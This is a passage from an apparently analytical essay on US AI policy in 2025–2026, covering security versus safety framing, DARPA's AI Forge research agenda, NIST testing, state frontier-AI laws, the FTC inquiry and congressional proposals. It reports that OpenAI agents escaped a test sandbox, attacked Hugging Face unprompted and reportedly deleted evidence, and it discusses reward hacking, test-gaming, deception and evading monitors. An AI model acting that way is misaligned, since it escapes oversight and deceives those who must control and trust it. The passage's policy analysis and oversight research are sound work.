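The measures of 2026 were less ordinary than revoking a predecessor's order, which any president may do at any time. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) lists powers that distinguish security agencies from other parts of government: classifying information, restricting who takes part in a programme and controlling how the public hears about it. The White House and the NSA used all three in the summer of 2026.

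Some evidence also suggests that institutions matter more than vocabulary. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest were "robustness" and "reliability" in American texts, "health" in European texts, and "stability" in Chinese texts. (The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.) They conclude that governments with a shared vocabulary regulate different things because each relies on the institutions it already has. Their American figures combine the Biden and Trump years, so they can't show whether the meaning of "safety" changed in 2025. But their conclusion suggests that moving a test from NIST to the NSA could change it more than renaming it would.

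### Safety without a threshold

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry. Their complaint is as much about AI companies and safety organisations as about the government. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue as follows:

1. In engineering, a system is safe if its risks stay below a level that society has agreed to tolerate. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed this approach during the Cold War. He recommended that nuclear power expose people to no more risk than everyday life does, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts were to estimate the risk, and democratic institutions were to decide how much to accept.
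2. No democratic process has set such a threshold for AI.
3. Companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own methods, but kept the engineers' terms. A "safety case", for instance, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one particular use. AI companies apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or a setting.
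4. Talk of an arms race with China makes these weaker standards look like a necessary price.
5. Military buyers will therefore trust systems that nobody has properly checked. Adversaries will exploit the flaws, and because military standards influence civilian ones, systems such as energy networks will become less safe too.

Critics can fairly answer Vance's dismissal in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety" by pointing out that the power plants he wanted to build are reliable because engineers worried about safety.

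CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek illustrates the difference between being safer than a rival and being safe enough. The American models did far better than DeepSeek's in the jailbreaking test, but they still responded to 8% of malicious requests. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that engineers use for safety equipment. Its weakest level allows a failure in 1% to 10% of the cases where the equipment is needed, and its strictest allows at most 0.01%. An 8% failure rate would fall in the weakest level. The scale is a rough fit, because it was not built for attackers who keep trying new wordings, but it shows that CAISI's comparison lacked an acceptable failure rate, which nobody had specified.

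Khlaaf and Myers West's third step is less convincing as a criticism of testing for dangerous abilities. An engineer can set a failure rate for a valve because valves have a known purpose and a long record of failures. A general chatbot has neither, and compiling such a record for engineered viruses would mean waiting for accidents to happen. In April 2025, they also called concerns about model autonomy speculative. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

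Their predictions about who would decide were half right. They expected technologists to set the thresholds, but under Order 14409 intelligence officials do, and the public had no part in the choice. The order's threshold only identifies which models need attention and doesn't define how much harm is tolerable. The predicted damage to military systems is hard to check because armed forces rarely publish such failures.

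The new vocabulary is also hard to blame for the military trend. Khlaaf and Myers West's own example is a Pentagon task force on generative AI that chose general tests of ability over traditional safety methods. The task force finished its work in December 2024, when Biden was still president.

### Does dropping rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, more or less takes the AI race for granted and asks whether giving up rules helps a country win it. Abiri calls giving up rules for this purpose the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up the policy as "win first, tidy up later". The policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold.

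One assumption Abiri disputes is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports results from a site where users vote for the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion in private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion. Cheaper computing, openly published models and researchers who change employers help followers catch up.

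CAISI estimated in 2026 that China was about eight months behind the US in general ability and four months behind in cyber. That gap is larger than 1.7% suggests, but it is hardly a lasting one, so Abiri's point still holds. Even a few months can help defenders such as banks, though, if the developer withholds the model from everyone else during that time, so the lead is most valuable to a country that keeps some safeguards.

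The policy also assumes that rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri replies that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this reply is indirect evidence about AI because it concerns environmental regulation, where reviews have found generally small effects on competitiveness. A mandatory 90-day review of every frontier model could plainly burden companies. But the most abrupt interruption of 2026 came from a security measure, the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's models. Companies that welcomed security language as an alternative to regulation may not have expected such controls.

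The last assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because a virus made with an American chatbot will infect Americans no matter which country is ahead.

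An official could argue that the United States didn't give up much, since Executive Order 14110 could not stop the release of an AI model. The greater loss may be the binding rules that might have followed, but no one knows whether Congress would have passed them.

The title's "mutually assured" also exaggerates how far China relaxed its rules. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft, and Abiri reads this as partly a response to competition. But the final rules kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control of political content.

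Abiri's claim that companies find the argument useful is better supported. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules could undermine national security. A company can use the same argument against almost any rule, even one unrelated to China.

### Can talk of a race start one?

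*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned about race language seven years before Trump's Action Plan. It distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race and examined how the two might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Race rhetoric can also help to produce a race. If the US announces that it intends to dominate AI, China has a reason to speed up its own plans, and the US can then cite China's response as proof that it was right.

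CNAS (2019) similarly argued that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind because it would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Deogin went further, claiming that a race can begin without a real competitor once officials believe their country's survival depends on supremacy.

Supporters of the security frame reply, with good evidence, that China is a real competitor regardless of the label. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that China had to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he was still calling for mastery of advanced chips. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that race language partly reflected real changes in strategy. American speeches did not create this rivalry, though they may have made it worse.

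"Race" can still be a poor description of AI competition. Hatz's review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons. One model in the review implies that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. It also implies, awkwardly for safety advocates, that investing in safety can increase the total risk if it makes a country confident enough to deploy immature systems sooner.

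In one well-documented case, an argument about competition with China weakened an American safeguard. After David Sacks reportedly warned Trump about losing the lead to China, the maximum review period in Order 14409 fell from 90 days to 30. The shorter period may have been wiser, but the argument that succeeded was about China, and nobody had to show that 30 days was long enough to find the dangers.

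### What security agencies can offer

One practical argument for justifying AI safeguards on national security grounds is that security agencies have more resources. CAISI is small and has no secure legal basis, whereas the NSA is well established and can test a model against classified methods of attack.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Hatz cites historians of early nuclear policy who concluded that secrecy damaged deliberation inside governments and the trust needed for cooperation. The unpublished 2026 framework drew complaints from almost every side.

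Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a more careful defence. They prefer to manage AI through ordinary regulation, but they argue that a country can protect others while it protects itself. A government that fears biological attacks might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA. Either step would make people in other countries safer. Requiring companies to guard their model weights against Chinese spies would also make the weights harder for terrorists to steal.

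Their historical example is biological weapons. States first gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a ban. Nathan Sears, whose work Deogin drew on, looked at ten dangers and counted biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer among the few where countries at least partly succeeded in acting to protect humanity as a whole. The two readings are compatible if states began the process out of national interest and completed it out of concern for humanity.

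Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that national security arguments encourage cooperation when officials fear the technology, but discourage it when they mainly want to defeat a rival. American officials showed both motives. In July 2026 CAISI tested a Chinese model jointly with its British counterpart, while the White House continued to promise dominance. Such promises make later agreements harder. According to Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it looked like an attempt to make American superiority permanent.

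Security arguments also attract both parties, as their supporters predicted. Senator Budd, a Republican, and Representative Khanna, a Democrat, both appealed to competition with China when they defended CAISI's published tests. So far, these arguments have produced agreement that the government should examine models, but no agreement on what should happen to a model that fails.

### Was it the argument or the event?

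Until the end of 2025, the evidence favored critics of the national security argument. Officials cited competition with China to justify removing rules, and the testing that survived was voluntary and poorly funded. Then, in June 2026, an administration hostile to "safety" formally backed testing before release. Supporters of the national security argument can fairly claim that this would have been harder if testing had still been presented as a "safety" policy.

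But officials had just seen what a model like Mythos could do to banks and browsers, and a demonstration like that might have moved any administration. Comparing three dangers helps separate the two explanations.

| Danger | Is there a hostile actor? | Event that alarmed officials or the public | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Mythos, April 2026 | An order with a secret threshold for review |
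| Biological weapons | Yes | Nothing as prominent | Voluntary tests at CAISI |
| Models acting without instructions | Not necessarily | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | No dedicated test in public |

Biological weapons fit the language of national security at least as well as cyberattacks do, and advocates had described them that way for years, but the order set a threshold only for cyber abilities. Security language alone was therefore not enough to produce a safeguard. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an event alone may not be enough either when there is no enemy to blame. Company leaders did, however, promise two months later to monitor their models and correct failures.

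Three cases can't prove much, and the unpublished framework may cover more than the order does. Its reported high-security environments could help contain a model that tries to escape as well as keep out thieves. Still, the pattern gives advocates reason to be cautious about relying on security arguments, which seem to work best after a frightening demonstration by a model that an attacker could use. Preventing a loss of control requires acting before such a demonstration, and there may be no attacker involved.

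## Which safety concerns survived the change of language?

Official documents can include concerns that people no longer work on and omit ones that scientists still study. The table below shows how ten concerns stood in late 2026. "Binding duty" means a federal duty on companies that build AI.

| Concern | Named in current federal texts? | Who is responsible | Money or staff | Binding duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
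| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | NIST's testing centre, with security agencies | Share of the centre's $10 million a year | No |
| Cyber misuse | Yes, in most detail | NSA, Treasury, CISA and the testing centre | Staff of established agencies | No standing duty, but one use of export controls |
| Theft of models | Yes | Defence, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies and the testing centre | Existing staff | No |
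| Loss of control and deception | Yes, as research problems | Pentagon's research agency; nobody publicly for testing | Research grants on offer | No |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Yes, mostly under other names | Pentagon's research agency, National Science Foundation and the testing centre | Same grants | Does not apply |
| Extinction | No | Nobody | None | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Mainly in older NIST guidance | NIST | NIST staff | None specific to AI |
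| Misinformation | Mainly in older NIST guidance | NIST | One consortium task group | No |
| Ideological bias (added) | Yes | Agencies that buy AI | Purchasing budgets | Yes, for sellers to the government |
| Foreign influence (added) | Yes | NIST's testing centre | Share of the same $10 million | No |

Nine of the ten concerns still appear in federal texts, but the table shows only one standing duty, which concerns the political slant of AI that the government buys. Biden's Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights and what they found when they tested for biological, cyber and self-copying abilities, and no federal duty has replaced that requirement.

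The testing centre has to spread its $10 million over five of these concerns, and federal pay also limits whom it can hire. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

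### Dangers that involve an attacker

In its section on frontier models, the July 2025 Action Plan says the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons (AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It adds that because American models are the most capable, their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have soon afterwards. An official can accept that reason for testing an American model without thinking that its maker has sold a defective product.

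The plan gave this testing to CAISI, to do with developers and with agencies that have weapons expertise. The centre was already doing such work and has continued it.

The Action Plan also covers what an attacker might do after using a chatbot, which is try to get synthetic DNA. It recommends requiring every institution with federal research money to get its synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. Biden had used research grants in the same way in 2023, but the Action Plan goes further by calling for the government to enforce the requirement instead of accepting voluntary assurances. It also calls for suppliers to share data, which could expose a customer who splits a suspicious order among several companies.

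Someone trying to make a virus probably has no federal grant, but a screening requirement attached to grants could still hinder them, because a supplier that must screen its university customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. So far the requirement is only a recommendation, and it binds nobody until agencies write it into their grant conditions. No federal rule requires developers to test whether their chatbots could guide a novice through making a virus.

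Cyber misuse gets far more attention. Besides the secret benchmark, Order 14409 told Homeland Security to issue directives requiring civilian agencies to improve their defences. It also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, according to the White House text. These provisions apply to agencies and criminals, not developers. The prosecution provision is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had instructed OpenAI's agents to break in.

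Model theft suits the language of security better than almost any other concern, and Order 14409 makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". But the one binding rule on model theft ended when Trump revoked Order 14110. In its place, the Action Plan recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also recommends standards to help data centres resist the most capable foreign governments, but only for centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, so a company's own training cluster could hold the same weights with weaker protection.

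Companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent theft, which may be why officials were content with cooperation. But that reason is based on the company's own losses, not on the harm to other people if a terrorist modified a stolen model so that it no longer refused harmful requests.

### Alignment research with a military purpose

The Action Plan acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and that this makes a model's behaviour hard to predict. Alignment researchers have raised the same concern for years. The plan treats it as a problem for defence and other uses "where lives are at stake", since a commander can't rely on an unpredictable system.

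The plan recommended research in three fields: interpretability, control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (the ability to keep working properly under attack). It called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the Pentagon, to launch a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed giving these fields priority in the national research strategy and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

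In January 2026, DARPA's AI Forge programme brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The resulting agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), came out in June and sets five challenges in each field.

The agenda addresses alignment directly and describes two "failures of intent". In goal misspecification, the training rewards something other than what people wanted, so a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to edit the tests. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. A drone whose landing pad was always beside a road in training might look for roads instead of the pad. DARPA wants models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.

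Another challenge concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, because the goals it has learned may differ from its operator's. Checking every action before it happens would make the agent too slow, so one proposal is to require approval only for high-stakes actions and to monitor the rest without making the agent wait. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox a month after the agenda came out.

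DARPA also wants tests that agents can't "game" after realizing they are being tested. The tests should look for deception and "goal drift" (an agent gradually moving away from its assigned purpose) and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Lutnick's June 2025 list of duties for CAISI had left out this difficult work. A year later, the work had a federal sponsor again, with CAISI as a partner.

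The agenda's military purpose does affect its content. One challenge deals with systems that keep learning during a mission, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA assumes that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make them secure. Someone whose main concern was safety might first ask whether to deploy them at all. The agenda also measures control mostly by whether a system does what its operator intends, so a system that faithfully carried out a reckless order would meet that standard.

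Still, a method for detecting deception in a military agent should work on a civilian one. ARI, which had welcomed CAISI's survival, praised the plan on similar grounds. Its *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan* lists the research provisions among policies that increase oversight while preserving America's lead.

Members of the alignment community noticed the overlap too. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge. Marge refers to "critical AI challenges facing our national security" and never mentions alignment, but the post introduces his letter as a step towards getting "alignment research" into government and military use.

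Projects are to last up to a year and cost $750,000 to $3 million or more. A $3 million project would equal nearly a third of CAISI's annual allocation, so these projects could become a substantial source of money for the field.

Universities were keen, and DARPA's *AI Forge* web page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call for information. But in August 2026 the programme's forum had 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. In November the forum's site, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, presented a second research agenda and listed no awards. The new agenda adds a field called AI assurance and a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. More than a year after the Action Plan, this research had official backing and a price range,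 but there was little public sign that anyone had been paid to do it.

### Building tests that nobody has to pass

The Action Plan calls for an "evaluations ecosystem". It asks NIST to write guidance so that agencies can test AI for their own purposes, asks federal science agencies to improve methods of measurement, and proposes secure testbeds in fields such as farming and health care. CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The plan describes evaluations as a way to measure "reliability and performance", terms that cover a buyer's concern with quality as well as an official's concern with danger. It also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which leaves room for some regulation.

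NIST had several of these pieces in place by late 2026. It had relaunched its consortium, and in July it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a testing platform that grades models in selected areas on data available only there (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

In August NIST published a draft called TEVV-Athlon, after the abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments and was open for public comment until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Another draft, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 November, classifies attacks on AI agents, which it calls "Agentic SI Systems", and ways to limit the damage. It is open for comment until 18 December.

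All this should make tests better, but it doesn't require any company to have its models tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, since the American and British institutes also test models, though only with the companies' consent. Its comparison with other products is fair, though, because car makers don't get to grade their own crash tests.

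The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from voluntary company fees, and assign them to companies. Assigning the auditors matters most, because an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can't choose its auditor has less influence over the result. The weak point is that the fees are voluntary, since companies with the most to hide would have little reason to join.

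### Two kinds of bias, two kinds of falsehood

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The summary in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists fairness, "with managed harmful bias", among the qualities of trustworthy AI. The Action Plan called for NIST to remove every reference to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Climate change was presumably included because training large models uses a great deal of energy, and a broad account of AI's harms would cover that energy use.

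NIST has been slow to revise its AI risk framework as the Action Plan instructed. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page said that the framework "is being revised" and still offered the 2023 version for download. In August, the online copy of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) cited the Action Plan's instruction and said that a revised version was in progress. More than a year after the instruction, companies looking for federal advice on AI risk could still read the passages that the White House wanted removed. NIST also kept using the older vocabulary in new work, releasing a concept note on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure in April 2026, although it had dropped that phrase from its consortium's list of skills.

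The instruction to NIST doesn't mention "bias" or "fairness", so NIST could delete its references to diversity programmes and keep its advice on measuring whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Anti-discrimination law applies to employers whether or not they use AI, so the concern about discrimination has some legal force outside AI policy, but it is no longer part of the testing of frontier models.

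Ideological bias has become a more prominent concern. Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said AI systems must "reflect truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias". He said the government would contract only with vendors whose models produce unbiased content. He argued that Americans won't adopt AI they suspect of steering them, much as Elizabeth Kelly had argued that safety leads to trust and trust to adoption.

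Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* includes one contributor's objection that such decisions "are not for the government to make", whether it prohibits content or requires it. The contributor found the provision "remarkably heavy-handed" in a plan that mostly removes rules. Kratsios can reply that any buyer may decide what to buy and that companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. That is a good argument about purchasing, but it is less convincing politically, because officials have to judge what counts as neutral and a company may prefer to keep a single version of its model that satisfies them.

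This concern, unlike others, got a binding rule largely because a president can set conditions for federal contracts without a new law. The same method would work for safety. For example, agencies could refuse to buy any frontier model whose developer hadn't tested whether it could help with biological weapons. A bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 takes a step in that direction for the Pentagon. It would have the secretary of defence write reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

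Concern about misinformation has split in a similar way. CAISI's mandate covers a Chinese model that repeats a false story favorable to the Communist Party, which counts as "malign foreign influence", but no current federal mandate clearly covers an American model that invents a false story about an election. A voter who believes either story is equally mistaken. Still, officials who see the fight against misinformation as censorship will think the distinction sensible, because it keeps the government from judging what Americans say to one another.

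Fake images and recordings kept more official attention than false statements did. The administration was willing to act on AI's social harms when there was an identifiable victim. CAISI's mandate had dropped the old institute's work on authenticating AI-generated content, but seven weeks later the Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning its research on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline. The stated reason was that forged evidence could deny people justice in court. Trump had also signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

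### State laws that still say "safety"

The laws that put duties on frontier developers are state laws. The table gives their main terms, as reported in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
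| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. That is little for companies of this size, so they may worry more about publicity than the fine.

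California's statute covers much of what federal texts now leave to research. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. The incidents a company must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If agents escaped a closed environment and hid what they had done, their developer would have to consider whether the incident met these conditions.

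In the virus case, California makes a large developer publish how it assesses and reduces the danger. The state doesn't set a maximum level of risk for the model, so a company could comply by honestly describing a weak procedure. The Illinois audits should make it harder for a company to publish a good procedure and then ignore it.

These laws exist despite federal pressure. Trump's order of December 2025 opposed state AI regulation in general, and the Action Plan recommends withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome rules. The plan also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it doesn't explain how to identify them. If Congress passes a national standard that overrides state law, the duties these state laws impose could disappear unless the standard includes similar ones.

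### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, started asking AI companies about safety in 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

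The FTC needed no new AI law for this, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises careful testing and doesn't do it, the commission could argue that the company has deceived its customers. This might give voluntary promises and published safety frameworks some legal force. The approach works less well for accidents before release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before there were customers who could have been deceived.

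The inquiry fits poorly with the Action Plan, which had ordered a review of FTC investigations from the Biden years to make sure that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". The review didn't cover new investigations, so the inquiry doesn't formally contradict the plan. But fifteen months later, the same administration's FTC was investigating two of the largest AI companies. The subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law, and an inquiry can end without a case.

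### Loss of control and extinction in Congress

Some members of Congress kept using the language of AI safety. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part before deploying them. Developers who broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

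The bill explicitly covers loss of control, which it defines broadly to include systems that pursue goals their operators never intended or that subvert attempts to oversee them or shut them down. Order 14409, issued eight months later, has no compulsory test and no provision on loss of control. Hawley's sponsorship shows that a Republican could still use safety language in 2025, when the executive branch had largely abandoned it. But the bill is only a proposal, and a president who rejected even a 90-day voluntary review is unlikely to support it.

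The Hugging Face attack renewed discussion of AI safety. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House discussed undisclosed safety measures with companies and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, a pending AI bill, in September. He wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of the attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

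Extinction is the only concern whose row in the first table is empty, but the change of language in 2025 made little difference to it. Biden's order hadn't mentioned extinction either, and the concern had always appeared more in open letters and Senate hearings than in any agency's list of duties. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is now the most prominent member of Congress warning about it.

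In September 2026, Sanders (2026) retold the story of the OpenAI agents in *Pause AI Development NOW*, based on what he had learned of the investigation. He wrote that the agents had deleted evidence to cover their tracks and that none of them had told a human what was happening. If so, the attack involved concealment as well as escape. Sanders also rejected the race framing, writing that a superintelligence beyond human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one.

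In his "national emergency" speech to the Senate on 1 December, Sanders said that experts had warned AI could "potentially wipe out all of humanity", while Congress let companies develop it without the most basic safeguards (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He wants to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until new safeguards are in place. Like the 2023 extinction statement, his speech used the urgent language of national security to describe a danger to the whole species.

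In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged people would call him an alarmist and that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument depends on how much harm a pause would do. Officials who expect China to use the time to take the lead think it would do great harm, while Sanders weighs that harm against the death of everyone.

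He has some public support. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November midterms, voters also approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message". The message is less clear than he suggests, because people can oppose a data centre near their homes for reasons unrelated to extinction.
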